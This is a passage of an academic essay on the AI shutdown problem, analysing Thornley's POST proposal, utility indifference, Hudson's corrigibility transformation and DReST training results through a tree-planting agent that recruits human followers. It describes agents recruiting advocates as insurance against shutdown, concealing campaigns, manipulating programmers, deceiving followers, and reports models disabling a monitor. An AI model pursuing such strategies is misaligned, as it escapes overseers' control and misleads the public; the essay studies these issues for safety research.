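Thornley writes the paperclip agent's trajectories as lists such as ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩, meaning 5 paperclips at the first timestep, 4 at the second, then shutdown. The list ends at shutdown, so paperclips made later seem not to count. But he also says the agent prefers whichever trajectory of a given length "results in" more paperclips. A factory that keeps running, or a person who has come to love paperclips, could make more of them long after the agent stops. His other main example, an agent that prefers a larger bank balance for its user, is also ambiguous, because an investment can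 keep growing after shutdown. POST is compatible with both readings, since it restricts only preferences between trajectories of different lengths.

The tree-planting agent's behavior depends on which reading we use. Suppose it follows Neutrality+ and gives equal weight to shutting down after the first step and to continuing to run. Each cell below adds the hectares for early shutdown to the hectares for continuing to run.

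| Choice | Counting only hectares planted before shutdown | Counting all hectares |
|---|---|---|
| Hire | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| Convert, version A | 9 + 19 = 28 | 15 + 19 = 34 |
| Convert, version B | 9 + 21 = 30 | 15 + 21 = 36 |

In version A, converts add nothing while the agent runs. An agent that counts only the hectares planted before shutdown will therefore hire people rather than convert them. Hiring is better for both possible run lengths, so Neutrality alone determines its choice. An agent that counts all hectares will convert people, because converting scores 34 and hiring scores 30. This agent again has the insurance motive, although it would never give anything up to prevent its own shutdown.

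Designers could weaken the motive by giving early shutdown less weight. If the weights on early shutdown and continued running sum to 1, the agent converts people when the weight on early shutdown exceeds one in six. An ordinary maximiser does so when the actual chance of a button press exceeds the same threshold. Thornley suggests giving early shutdown a small weight so that the agent will make long-term plans. But the threshold falls as followers become more productive. If the converts planted 30 hectares after a shutdown instead of 6, a weight of about 3.4% would be enough for the agent to convert them.

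The example also makes hiring look better than it should, because it ends with the second step. An agent that keeps running will presumably shut down eventually, and its converts could then plant their 6 hectares. That would raise the total for converting and running on from 19 to 25, compared with 20 for hiring. Converting would then be better at both lengths, so no choice of weights could make hiring the better option.

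Because the weight is fixed, the neutral agent may also prepare for a shutdown that is very unlikely. At a 1% chance of Press in version A, the neutral agent with equal weights still converts, recruiting people to carry on its goals. An ordinary maximiser, which would fight to stay on, hires instead, because hiring scores 19.9 and converting scores 18.96.

In version B, where converts help while the agent runs, a lasting movement can arise as a by-product under either reading. When only the hectares planted before shutdown count, the two choices tie at 30 with equal weights, and any lower weight on early shutdown makes the agent convert people. The agent would also refuse to recruit the same people with an end date, because the 0.1 hectare reduction in planting makes the result slightly worse at both lengths. A goal that stops counting at shutdown therefore removes the agent's reason to want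 a lasting movement but gives it no reason to avoid leaving one behind.

In a 2024 post on an earlier form of the proposal, Thornley wrote that designers would still need to find a way to train the agents not to care about what happens after their shutdown. He expected this training would also leave the agents little reason to build subagents that resist shutdown. The July 2026 revision of his paper keeps the phrase "results in" and doesn't address how to train agents this way. His 2024 remark is fairly good evidence that POST alone doesn't make an agent stop caring about what happens after shutdown.

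The two requirements would work well together. An ordinary maximiser that counts only what happens before shutdown has a strong reason to resist, because nobody can add to its score once it is off. In version A, it would lose 10 hectares to an early shutdown after converting, while an agent that counts all hectares would lose only 4. Neutrality stops the agent from acting on this stronger incentive, so designers could narrow the goal without making shutdown harder.

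Designers would have to choose the goal's stopping point carefully. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so that a robot will still take care not to be hit by a car. If a fire destroys the agent and the signal never comes, the agent counts as never having shut down. A goal that includes everything planted before the signal would then include everything planted after the fire by people the agent had recruited. As under utility indifference, the agent would still have reason to recruit people as insurance against fires and bankruptcies. To remove this motive, the goal would have to exclude anything planted after the agent stops working for any reason.

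### Supporters in place of a robot

Thornley concedes that neutral agents will sometimes manage the news by making shutdown depend on how things turn out. In his example, an agent earns $2 over two timesteps, and then a coin is tossed. If the toss goes badly, the agent earns nothing more and shuts down one timestep later. If it goes well, the agent could earn another $3, but it has an 80% chance of being shut down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot to resist that shutdown, which lowers the chance to 20%.

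If shutdown comes early, the agent earns $2 with or without the robot. If it comes late, the expected total is $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it, because the robot makes a late shutdown more likely to follow a good toss. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot, since doing so is no worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late.

The example also works with people in place of the robot and hectares in place of dollars. Before the toss, the tree-planting agent can recruit supporters who will beg the programmers to keep it running, and who will succeed as often as the robot would. The figures are the same, so the agent recruits them.

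Not all of Thornley's replies apply to people. He points out that the agent must commit itself, or another agent under its control, in advance, because once it has seen the toss it would no longer give anything up to resist. The agent doesn't need to control human supporters, who plead because they believe in the project, and it has no reason to give anything up to quiet them. Supporters don't need to know about the toss either, because the programmers threaten an early shutdown only after a good toss. They need only ordinary loyalty, unlike the campaigners a utility-indifferent agent could reward.

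He also replies that commitments have a cost. If the robot costs $1, the totals with it fall to $1 for an early shutdown and $2.33 for a late one, and the agent does better without it. With equal weights, the agent breaks even if the robot costs about 42 cents. This is a good reply for a robot that can hold off a team of engineers, because such a robot would be expensive. But an agent that talks to people all day might gain a supporter for very little. In version B, if the agent keeps running, the converts bring in more than it cost to recruit them, and any pleading they do costs nothing extra.

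Thornley adds that the cheapest way to make a commitment will usually be an obvious one. Suppose the agent can build the robot secretly for $1, with a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, or openly for 50 cents, with a 99% chance. The neutral agent ignores the difference in risk and saves the 50 cents, so people will almost certainly notice and shut it down.

The prediction seems plausible for recruitment, since a public appeal usually takes less effort than a secret campaign. But the remedy works less well, because engineers can dismantle a half-built robot, while shutting down the agent doesn't change the minds of people it has already persuaded. If the goal counts trees planted after shutdown, the programmers who shut the agent down will have caused the event it recruited people for.

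Openness may not be the agent's best option either if overseers respond in other ways. Suppose the agent counts all hectares in version A, and a public campaign leads officials to warn people about it. Half the converts lose interest, so the rest plant only 3 hectares after an early shutdown. A discreet campaign avoids the warnings but reduces planting at the start by another half-hectare. With equal weights, the open campaign scores 12 + 19 = 31 and the discreet one 14.5 + 18.5 = 33. The agent therefore chooses secrecy, to keep others from dissuading its converts. If it counted only hectares planted before shutdown, it would still hire.

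Thornley also has a reply about commitments that are easiest to make in secret. He expects the agent to use them mainly in a fairly harmless way, to shut itself down at once unless it gets the very best news. But this reply covers only how the agent influences its own shutdown, and the agent in this example recruits people for what they will plant after it shuts down.

Even an agent that counts only hectares planted before shutdown can have a reason to recruit. In another of Thornley's difficult cases, an agent takes surviving an attempt to resist shutdown as evidence of its own power, and so expects to make more paperclips in long trajectories. Followers could provide similar evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the recruits in version A will be devoted, keep the agent running and plant 4 extra hectares. Otherwise they do nothing and the agent shuts down early. The agent runs on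 after recruiting only if its followers are devoted, so it expects 23 hectares in that case. Converting then scores 9 + 23 = 32 under Neutrality+, compared with 30 for hiring, even though converting averages only 11.8 hectares and hiring would average 15 at a 50% chance of Press.

Thornley expects such cases to cause little trouble. Surviving without resisting is also good news for the agent, because it suggests that people will let it continue its work. An agent that resists will also put as little as possible into resisting. Both points apply to recruitment. The effect should also shrink as the agent learns how devoted its followers are.

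### What the training experiments measured

Armstrong and Holtman specify utility functions but don't show how to train a system to have them. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) train agents to satisfy POST in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, using a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same short game many times without remembering earlier rounds. Its reward for a round shrinks if it chose the same trajectory-length in earlier rounds, so its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible within it.

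The early tests used very simple agents. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks that move around a grid collecting coins. In one grid, the agent shuts down after two moves unless it steps on a button that delays shutdown by one move. It can reach a coin worth 2 in the short game or one worth 4 in the longer game. An ideal agent presses the button half the time and always takes the most valuable coin it can reach before shutdown.

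The networks received a neutrality score for how evenly they spread their choices over the lengths, and a usefulness score for the share of available coins they collected at the length they chose. On new grids, networks trained with an ordinary reward scored 0 for neutrality, while those trained with DReST scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm. The DReST networks also scored higher for usefulness, at 0.74 compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the networks trained with an ordinary reward.

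Cullen and colleagues also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts about tasks such as drafting a policy memo. Each prompt offered a better and a worse result for a short run, and a better and a worse result for a long one. After training, both models split their choices almost evenly between the better short result and the better long one.

A harder test checked whether the models would give up points to influence when they were shut down, an option the training prompts had never offered. In one of its 500 prompts, the model is writing a mayor's speech. If it does nothing, there is a 60% chance of an early shutdown with a speech scoring 4, and a 40% chance of a later one with a speech scoring 9. It can spend time cutting the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the speech will then score a point less in either case. Doing so raises the expected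 score from 6 to 6.5, so an ordinary maximiser would interfere and a neutral agent would not.

DReST training cut the average probability of interfering from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama. The share of prompts on which interfering was the most likely answer fell from 59% to 1% in Qwen and from 53% to zero in Llama. This is decent evidence that the effect of the training carries over from simple choices to gambles. But both models still fall well short of Neutrality, which requires an agent never to give anything up for such a shift. If Qwen sampled its answers from these probabilities, it would still interfere in about three cases out of ten.

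The published examples include nothing that keeps earning points after the model is shut down, such as a machine that collects coins or a volunteer who improves the mayor's speech. Only the penalty for repeating a length carries over from one round to the next. A model that cared about everything it caused would therefore earn the same reward as one that cared only about what happened before shutdown, so the training does not favor either goal. A test could distinguish the two by letting the model accept a lower score in exchange for leaving behind volunteers who would finish the speech.

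Thorstad objects to the loss of performance. A trained agent chooses the shorter game half the time however many coins the longer one offers, so it can forgo any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that the total number of coins would match the ordinary notion of usefulness better than their score does. Thornley argues that capable agents never choose between lengths that are certain. This partly answers the objection, because it implies that the random choosing would disappear outside training.

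A neutral agent would still be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent steals $2 when it could have earned $1 honestly, although stealing will probably get it shut down before it can make another $100. Similarly, fear of alarming its programmers wouldn't stop a neutral agent from using manipulation to recruit people. Thornley's remedy is to shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. Shutting down and retraining a recruiting agent could also stop it from recruiting more people, but would do nothing about those it had already won over.

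### Agents that want to be switched off

Some agents are designed to want shutdown rather than to be neutral about it. Thornley doubts that such agents would be very useful, partly because an agent can get itself shut down by behaving badly. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson argue in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025) that they could be useful. If shutdown is the only thing an agent wants for its own sake, it doesn't care how many trees anyone plants afterwards, so it has no reason to recruit people to keep planting them.

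An agent that wants to be shut down might still want people to keep it off. Suppose it scores one point for each of the next ten years that it spends switched off. If it shuts down now, there is a 50% chance that the programmers restart it permanently after a year, so it expects 5.5 points. It could instead spend the first year persuading people that nobody should ever restart it. If that cuts the chance of a restart to 10%, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 points, so it would stay on for that year to recruit them.

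These guards would be advocates in the full sense. They might be harmless, or even welcome if the agent was dangerous, but they would be a problem if the programmers wanted to restart it after a repair.

The motive disappears if the agent values only the moment of shutdown and not staying off, or if nobody can restart it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a model by Martin and colleagues in which the agent heads as soon as it can for a "death" state that it can never leave. This agent doesn't need guards because it can't be restarted, but it also does no work.

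### Goals that stop counting on a fixed date

Designers might also give the agent a deadline, so that only trees planted by the end of a certain season count. If the agent is shut down before the deadline, trees that its converts plant between the shutdown and the deadline still add to its score, which would not happen with a goal that stops counting at shutdown.

In version A, suppose the agent's second step lasts one season and the converts plant their 6 hectares over three seasons, 2 a season. If only hectares planted by the end of the second step count towards the goal, the converts add just 2. An ordinary maximiser then converts only if the chance of Press exceeds one in two, rather than one in six. For a neutral agent with equal weights, converting scores 11 + 19 = 30, the same as hiring. The deadline weakens the insurance motive, though a later deadline would weaken it less.

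Giving an ordinary maximiser a fixed deadline has another advantage. If its goal covers only what happens before shutdown, the agent can extend that period by staying on. It can't move a fixed deadline, so it has no reason to resist being switched off after the deadline, and it gains nothing extra from followers who would continue for years afterwards.

The wording of the goal also affects whether an agent has reason to recruit people. If the goal is "hectares planted by the end of the year", nothing that happens after that date counts. But an agent judged at the end of the year on "a forest that will last" would have reason to win advocates right up to the deadline, because people who will look after the trees for decades make the forest more likely to last. This is true even though the agent's score could never change after the deadline.

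### What a request to stop tells the agent

All of these designs are based on the assumption that an agent needs special preferences to accept shutdown. Thorstad questions this using the example of his dog. When it picks up something revolting on a walk, it would rather eat it, but once told to drop it, it prefers to obey and does. Thorstad argues that an AI agent might treat a request to shut down in the same way, because the request is evidence that carrying on could have terrible results, and because an agent with some regard for human wishes would mind disobeying it.

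Thorstad aims this argument at the claim that it is hard to build agents that will stop when their actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The argument is persuasive when the request to stop is urgent and well explained, and the agent is doing something disastrous. Planting extra trees is much less serious, and Thorstad grants that agents may not always do what people want.

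Timing also limits the argument, because the tree-planting agent recruits its converts before anyone asks it to stop. An agent that obeys a shutdown request when it comes could still leave a movement behind. It might try to call off its followers first, but they may not care what the programmers want.

However, Thorstad's point about evidence can also apply to the earlier choice, because an agent that plans ahead can consider what it would learn from a press. The programmers might press the button because the planting itself does harm, in which case the agent should expect its converts to go on doing harm after it has stopped. Suppose that each hectare, including those already planted, then counts as minus one. In version A, at a 50% chance of Press, an ordinary maximiser that counts all hectares stops recruiting once it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that a press would mean the planting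 is harmful.

If the AI expects the programmers to press the button for some other reason, such as cost or a better model, the request gives it no evidence against planting trees. It then has as much reason as before to want people who will keep planting them.

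## Whether rules about successor agents cover persuaded people

Changing how an agent values shutdown does not reliably remove its reasons for leaving followers behind. Designers could instead restrict what it may leave behind, and the literature already has such a rule for machines. Under the fourth desideratum of Soares and colleagues, an agent has reason to build subagents and successors "only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands". Later authors often set this requirement aside. Thorstad excludes it from his version of the shutdown problem, and Thornley focuses on whether people can shut down the agent itself. None of them considers whether the rule covers people the agent has persuaded.

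### Built or persuaded

The case for including persuaded people rests on the rule's purpose, which is to preserve the programmers' ability to correct or stop the system as it grows. Suppose the programmers shut down the tree-planting agent because it is covering good farmland. If trees then cover another 6 hectares, it makes little difference to the farmers whether a robot or a person the agent had persuaded planted them.

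Some formal models also make no distinction between machines and people. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* treats everything in the world, including people and their institutions, as a physical process. It does not assume that an agent can tell a machine it controls by digital commands from a person it controls by messages over the internet.

A rule that covers only machines would also push the agent towards persuading people. Suppose that in version A, where converts add nothing while the agent runs, the agent can also build a robot that ignores the shutdown button. Building the robot takes as much effort as winning converts, and the robot would plant 8 hectares after a shutdown. At a 50% chance of Press, an ordinary maximiser scores 18 with the robot, 17 with converts and 15 with hired workers. If the designers forbid the robot, the agent turns to converts and loses only one point.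 Soares and colleagues separately require that a corrigible agent not manipulate or deceive its programmers, but this requirement doesn't protect the public.

The argument that these rules don't cover persuaded people begins with the word "construct". An agent that persuades someone changes one of that person's many goals, perhaps by giving good reasons, but it doesn't construct the person. Someone who takes up tree planting after learning that bare hillsides erode still has a reason to plant after the agent shuts down, because the hillsides will keep eroding.

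The part of the rule about obeying shutdown commands fits people even worse, because a digger can have a stop function but volunteers have no obligation to obey the programmers. An agent that followed the rule literally could recruit only people who would stop planting on the programmers' orders, so it would have reason to look for submissive recruits or to make them submissive. The resulting movement would obey a software company, which could easily be more worrying than a movement that just plants trees.

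The rule would also cover far too many people. An agent that answers millions of questions will change some lives by accident, and if each of those people counted as a successor, it could hardly teach anyone anything. Even for machines, Soares and colleagues warn against spreading shutdown behaviour "at all costs", because an agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. An agent with a similar duty towards people would have to keep checking on everyone it had ever influenced.

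The objections seem decisive against applying the rule as written, but they leave the farmers' complaint unresolved, and an agent could still replace a forbidden robot with converts. Programmers can reasonably insist that no unstoppable machines remain after a shutdown, but not that nobody still believes anything the agent said. A rule for people would therefore have to distinguish between kinds of influence.

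### Holtman's hobby club

Holtman raises the case of people after describing a problem with machine subagents. In one simulation, his car-factory agent can build a second assembly line run by a subagent. One type of subagent stops when the agent sends a signal, while the other costs the same and builds petrol cars whatever happens. With only the correction term, the agent is indifferent between them. An added penalty makes it choose the type that stops. But the penalty is based on a shutdown utility that counts only fully assembled cars, so the agent still has no reason to put a stop function in a subagent that builds only petrol engines.

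He then imagines people building the engines. The agent founds and subsidises a hobby club whose members meet for fun and make engines for its cars. When someone presses the button, the subsidies will probably end, but Holtman asks whether the agent would also have the right to disband the club. If it did, and the members wanted to start another club with their own money, would it have to stop them?

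He tentatively suggests borrowing a boundary from property rights. An agent would then "stop" by minimising some basic physical quantities, such as motion and the speed of certain energy conversions, in the parts of the world it owns. The agent's lathes would stop, but the members could rent a shed and continue the work there.

This is a sensible answer to the question about a new club, because an agent required to disband human groups would have to keep running to do it, which would defeat the purpose of the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues see a similar difficulty with half-finished buildings, since an agent that had to take them down would need to keep parts of itself active for hours or days.

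However, the agent can give its property away before anyone presses the button. Suppose the converts in version A use tools that belong to the agent. If it still owns the tools when it shuts down, the converts must find their own, so they plant 2 hectares instead of 6. At a 50% chance of Press, converting then scores 15, no better than hiring. If the agent gives them the tools beforehand, converting scores 17 again. The boundary therefore gives an ordinary maximiser a reason to transfer its property to the converts before it can be shut down.

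Designers could restrict gifts, but that would not cover the members' enthusiasm or any false beliefs the agent gave them, because neither was ever the agent's property. The boundary would not distinguish a club whose members enjoy making engines from one whose members make them because the agent falsely told them there was an emergency.

Holtman doesn't develop the boundary further and relies mainly on a different incentive. An agent that is unsure which tasks it will need done later should prefer helpers it can stop and redirect. Among people, this favours contractors over advocates, because a hired planter will dig a pond tomorrow if paid enough, while someone devoted to trees may refuse. But an agent that recruits people as insurance wants help when it can't redirect anyone, so their flexibility has no value to it then.

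He also suggests that society could make components with stop functions cheaper than those without. The equivalent for people would be to make hiring them cheaper than persuading them. That would be difficult, since an AI agent can talk to people at very little cost.

### Copies and recruits

Thornley has a different reply to the worry about successors. An agent that wants help can easily copy itself, since this only means copying a long list of numbers, and if the original is neutral about when it shuts down, so are the copies. Making a capable agent that isn't neutral is much harder. The original would have to change the copy's parameters without damaging its abilities, probably by training it, and would then have its own problem of getting the new agent to do what it wanted. People could also watch for attempts to do this and train agents not to try.

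In an online reply to a question about subagents, Thornley grants that POST alone does not guarantee that an agent won't create them. An agent that satisfies POST would create subagents if doing so looked good enough at every trajectory-length. He adds that the agent would not give anything up to hide them, so people would probably notice.

This reply works fairly well for machines, but copies also inherit the original's faults. An October 2026 update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that the order of the answer options partly caused some of its earlier language-model results, so the large improvements in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct deserve less weight. In new tests that shuffled the options, a larger model, Qwen3-14B, gave up points to influence its shutdown in 68% of answers after DReST training, compared with 87% after ordinary fine-tuning. A copy of the DReST-trained model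 would presumably do so just as often.

Even a perfectly neutral copy is neutral only about its own shutdown. Suppose it could give up one hectare to protect the original agent, which would then plant 10 more. If the copy's goal counts all hectares, protecting the original is a net gain of 9 hectares no matter how long the copy itself runs, so the copy would do it.

The reply fails for people because the agent doesn't have to create them. A recruit can already plan, drive a truck and raise money. Recruits also aren't neutral, since people commonly make sacrifices to save a project they love. The agent can find capable people like this almost anywhere, without the difficult training run it would need to produce a capable machine that isn't neutral.

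Recruiting people is also harder to notice than training a successor. Most agents rarely start training runs, but chatbots routinely talk to people. Overseers could read the transcripts, but they would have to distinguish recruitment from a lot of harmless advice.

One part of the reply does apply to recruits, because the agent would have trouble getting them to do what it wanted, probably more than with a machine it had trained. They might quarrel, lose interest or decide that the movement should pursue a different goal.

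People's independence makes them safer successors in some ways. Soares and colleagues expect a maximising agent to protect its goal from change, but a person has other goals that compete with the trees. After a shutdown, the programmers can tell the converts the truth and argue with them, without access to any code. People also can't be copied, so a movement has to win its members one at a time.

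These advantages depend on how the agent treats its recruits. Suppose the programmers explain why they pressed the button, and the converts in version A then plant 3 hectares instead of 6. If the chance of Press is 50%, an ordinary maximiser scores 15.5 by converting people and 15 by hiring them. If it gives up another half-hectare at the start to teach its converts to distrust the programmers, they plant all 6 hectares and its score rises to 16.5. An agent that wants insurance therefore has a reason to make its recruits less open to the programmers' explanations, even though that openness makes people safer than machines.

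### Hudson's secondary agents

The most developed rule about new agents comes from Hudson (2025), who introduced a "corrigibility transformation". The transformation rewrites almost any goal so that an agent accepts changes to the goal, including shutdown, when they arrive through a designated channel. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) gives the current version.

The agent first receives the power to refuse updates at no cost, so it has no reason to spend anything on preventing them. It then earns a reward for each action at the moment it chooses:

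R = Q(s, a₀) + δ if it accepts updates

R = Q(s, a₀) if it refuses them

Q(s, a₀) is the long-run score the agent would expect under its original goal if it took action a in situation s and refused all updates. The agent receives this amount whether or not it refuses, so the small bonus δ makes accepting the better choice. The agent also considers only the immediate reward, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

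With a bonus of 0.1, the tree-planting agent scores 20.1 for hiring and accepting updates. Converting and accepting scores 19.1 in version A and 21.1 in version B, where converts also help while the agent runs. Utility indifference gives the same ranking for a similar reason. The converts' 6 hectares exist only if the agent shuts down, and Q assumes that it refuses to. The transformation removes the motive to recruit people as insurance against shutdown through the designated channel, but the agent in version B still gains advocates as a by-product.

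Hudson defines "secondary agents" as all the agents that the first one creates, plus any that those agents create in turn. The extended method lets the agent refuse updates to its secondary agents as well as to itself, so it has no reason to avoid building ones that accept updates. It also penalises any action that creates an agent that isn't "recursively corrigible". A recursively corrigible agent accepts updates and has no incentive to create agents that don't. The penalty is larger than the difference between the best and worst actions, so the agent never gains by breaking the rule. Hudson proves that the resulting goal is itself recursively corrigible.

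The proof assumes that the list of forbidden actions has already been specified. Hudson does not settle which actions create agents, but suggests that for now the list could contain those that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That list would not include persuading someone to plant trees, or even persuading a volunteer to do the forbidden training, as long as the agent itself only talks.

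Designers could add Convert to the list. In version B, a penalty of 2 would lower Convert's score from 21 to 19, and the agent would hire instead. Hudson also proves that the method doesn't reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update. But performance in the proof is defined by the goal with the penalty included, so the lost hectare wouldn't count as a reduction.

The harder problem is deciding which conversations belong on the list. The definition of corrigibility doesn't help, because it doesn't separate honest teaching from manipulation. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would never change if the goal were certain to survive every update through the designated channel. Nobody has such a channel to another person's mind, so no updates can arrive, and every person passes if the definition is read literally. A robot without a channel would pass too, which can't be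 the intention. If the definition also required a working channel, every person would fail, and the penalty would outweigh any benefit of teaching someone to plant trees.

The power to refuse updates would be even worse if it extended to people the agent has persuaded. The closest thing to updating a follower is a conversation with someone who disagrees, and no designer should let an agent block such conversations.

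Soares and colleagues distrust penalties of this kind because an agent that still has a reason to deceive will search for ways of influencing people that fall outside the definition of deception. Such an agent could easily find a way around the proposed list, which contains only training runs.

The experiments don't settle any of this, though one of them strongly supports the basic method. Hudson told three language models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat on a coding task. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. Instructions to pursue the transformed goal cut this to 1%. But the models had no way to create other agents or recruit anyone.

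### A disclosure test

A rule for people could depend on how they would respond to the truth about the agent rather than on whether they obey it. One possible test, which none of these works proposes, is to ask whether a person would continue the work if the agent were gone, the pay ended and someone told them about the agent's methods. That account would also include what the agent was trying to achieve, which of its claims were false and how it chose what to tell each person.

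| Person | Goes on without the agent? | Goes on without pay? | Goes on after disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid campaigner | Yes, while the money lasts | No | Does not arise |
| Convinced student | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deceived follower | Yes | Yes | No |

A campaigner paid to hand out leaflets about tree planting is a contractor, and ending her pay works as well as a stop command. But if the agent has set aside ten years' wages, someone has to be able to cancel the payments. She might also come to believe the leaflets and continue unpaid, in which case whether the rules cover her would depend on how she responded to disclosure.

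The convinced student learned about erosion from the agent, checked the facts in a textbook and changed his degree to forestry. He is fully an advocate, but he has his own reasons and knows where they came from. The programmers are free to argue with him if they want him to stop, but they have no more right to control him than a teacher has to control a former pupil.

The deceived follower plants trees because the agent told her that her valley would otherwise flood, citing a survey that it had made up. She works unpaid, so neither the agent's absence nor an end to any payments would stop her, but learning that the survey was fake would. She is the closest human equivalent of the digger that keeps digging. Telling her the truth is the closest equivalent of a stop function, although it works only if she decides to stop.

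This suggests a replacement for the fourth desideratum when it is applied to people. An agent may persuade people only by methods that would still work if disclosed, and it must leave the programmers a record of what it told those people. Designers would have to enforce this separately in an agent with utility indifference because, by Theorem 6, such an agent won't give up even 0.1 hectare to keep records that matter only after Press.

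The test does not remove the insurance motive, because the student and the follower may plant the same number of trees after a shutdown. But a policy of always disclosing could change which of them the agent prefers. In version A, deceived converts would then plant nothing after a shutdown, so converting by deception would score 19 − 10p, always less than the 20 − 10p for hiring. Converts who had been persuaded honestly would still plant their 6 hectares. An agent that wanted insurance would therefore do better by telling the truth, unless it could keep its lies out of the record.

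The test can also give wrong answers. If the deceived follower has sold her house and moved in with the other planters, she may carry on after learning the truth because her friends and her living are there. She would pass, although a lie put her in that position. It would help to also ask whether she would have joined if she had known the truth at the start. Conversely, the student might fail if he gave up forestry in anger at learning that a machine had singled him out, even though everything it told him was true.

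People are also poor at predicting what would change their minds, so the programmers might have to make the disclosure to find out. Formal measures of manipulation are meant to work without such predictions.

The programmers could give the members of Holtman's hobby club the same test by ending the subsidies and telling them that the agent had founded the club to get engines for its cars. Some members would probably leave. Anyone who still wanted to build engines would be pursuing a hobby with their own money, and the agent would have no duty to stop them.

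## Charging for lasting influence in the shutdown utility

A rule against certain kinds of influence needs a list of forbidden actions. Designers could avoid writing one by letting the agent talk to anyone and lowering its score whenever people carry on its work after it shuts down. The shutdown utility seems the natural place for this penalty. Arbital suggests that under this utility the agent should halt its tasks "in a way that minimizes their further impact", and people who keep planting trees are a further impact. Under utility indifference, though, the penalty has no effect on whom the agent recruits. Designs in which the penalty does affect the agent's choices before the button press have other faults, some of which give the agent new reasons to recruit.

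### How the correction term refunds the charge

Suppose the shutdown utility subtracts 100 points if any advocates outlast the agent. Until now, the tree-planting agent has scored 1 for shutting down and 0 for refusing. With the penalty, an agent that has advocates would score −99 for shutting down and 0 for refusing, because nobody can outlast an agent that never stops. Refusing must therefore score less than the worst shutdown. For example, a shutdown that leaves no advocates behind could score 0, one that does could score −100, and a refusal could score −1,000.

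In version B, where converts also help while the agent runs, the scores are:

| Choice | Normal utility if nobody presses | Shutdown utility after Press | Correction term | Total after Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Convert, without the charge | 21 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Convert, with the charge | 21 | −100 | 121 | 21 |

The correction term is added to the shutdown utility to make the two cases equal, so it grows by exactly 100 and cancels the charge. The agent still prefers Convert by 21 to 20. A charge of a million points would raise the correction term to 1,000,021 and leave the choice unchanged.

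This refund is part of what the correction is meant to do. Armstrong gives the example of a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the customers are underage. If the robot adds up its rewards for both jobs, it expects 0.99 points per customer from giving everyone a wristband and about 0.50 from giving them only to people who look old enough, so it gives one to everybody. A correction between the two jobs cancels what the robot would gain in drink sales from how it hands out wristbands, and it goes back to judging ages. But the same subtraction stops the tree-planting agent from preparing for a charge that it will face only after its goal changes.

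A charge that applies only after Press is either refunded by the correction or gives the agent a reason to prevent Press. Designers might try to exempt the charge from the correction. Convert would then score 21 − 100p, where p is the chance of Press, and the agent would hire whenever p exceeded 1%. However, an agent that had already won some converts by accident would score 21 if nobody pressed the button and −79 if somebody did. At a 50% chance of Press, its expected score would be −29. If it gave up a hectare to manipulate its programmers and cut that chance to 30%, its expected score would rise to −10, so it would do so.

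A charge in the normal utility avoids this problem, because the agent faces it whether or not anyone presses the button. Hudson similarly puts his penalty for creating incorrigible agents into the goal that his transformation starts from.

### What the charge does after the button press

After Press, the agent follows the shutdown utility alone. The charge now has some force, but what it does depends on its wording.

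If the agent loses points for influence it has already exerted, such as 1 point for every person it converted before Press, the total loss is the same whatever it does next, so the penalty has no effect.

If it pays for influence that continues, it has a reason to talk its followers out of planting. Suppose it loses 1 point for each hectare that converts plant after it shuts down, and 0.1 points for each day it delays. It has four options:

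| Action after Press | Hectares still planted | Days of delay | Shutdown utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Send everyone a truthful explanation | 3 | 1 | −3.1 |
| Argue with each convert in turn | 1 | 20 | −3 |
| Spread a false rumour that the saplings carry a disease | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |

The agent spreads the rumour. It still does so if the charge for delay rises to 5 points a day, because spreading the rumour then scores −5 and stopping at once scores −6. Above 6 points a day the agent stops at once, but then the charge on its followers has no effect.

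The half-finished building that Soares and colleagues describe poses a similar difficulty. Even stopping at once is risky there, because heavy machinery left without control could hurt people nearby. Soares and colleagues also warn that an order to dispose of dangerous materials risks what Nick Bostrom calls a "perverse instantiation", an outcome that, like the rumour about diseased saplings, meets the letter of an instruction but defeats its purpose.

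Penalizing lasting influence causes more trouble when the agent has influenced people than when it has built something. A demolition crew can undo the agent's work on a half-built wall without its help. But if the agent runs a second campaign to undo its effect on its followers, it gains more influence over them just after its makers have decided to stop it. Soares and colleagues compare penalties for deception to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. The comparison also fits an agent that persuades people before the button press and talks them out of it afterwards.

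One way out is to fix the charge at the moment of Press. The charge would be based on a forecast, made at that moment, of how many hectares the agent's converts will plant, and nothing the agent did later could change it. The agent could then stop at once, and the programmers could tell the converts the truth. But a charge fixed at Press can influence only what the agent does before Press, and under utility indifference the agent expects the charge to be fully offset. The idea needs a design in which the shutdown utility affects the agent's plans.

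### Fixed weights and the outcome pump

The shutdown utility does affect the agent's plans under the fixed-weight rule that Arbital illustrates with a lottery ticket. However likely Press really is, the agent maximises

0.75 · E[U_N | no Press; a₁] + 0.25 · E[U_S | Press; a₁]

The agent has no direct reason to make Press more or less likely, because the weights stay the same. The rule also subtracts nothing, so a charge in the shutdown utility counts from the start. With a charge of 1 point per hectare planted by converts after shutdown, the scores in version B are:

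| Choice | Normal utility | Shutdown utility | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
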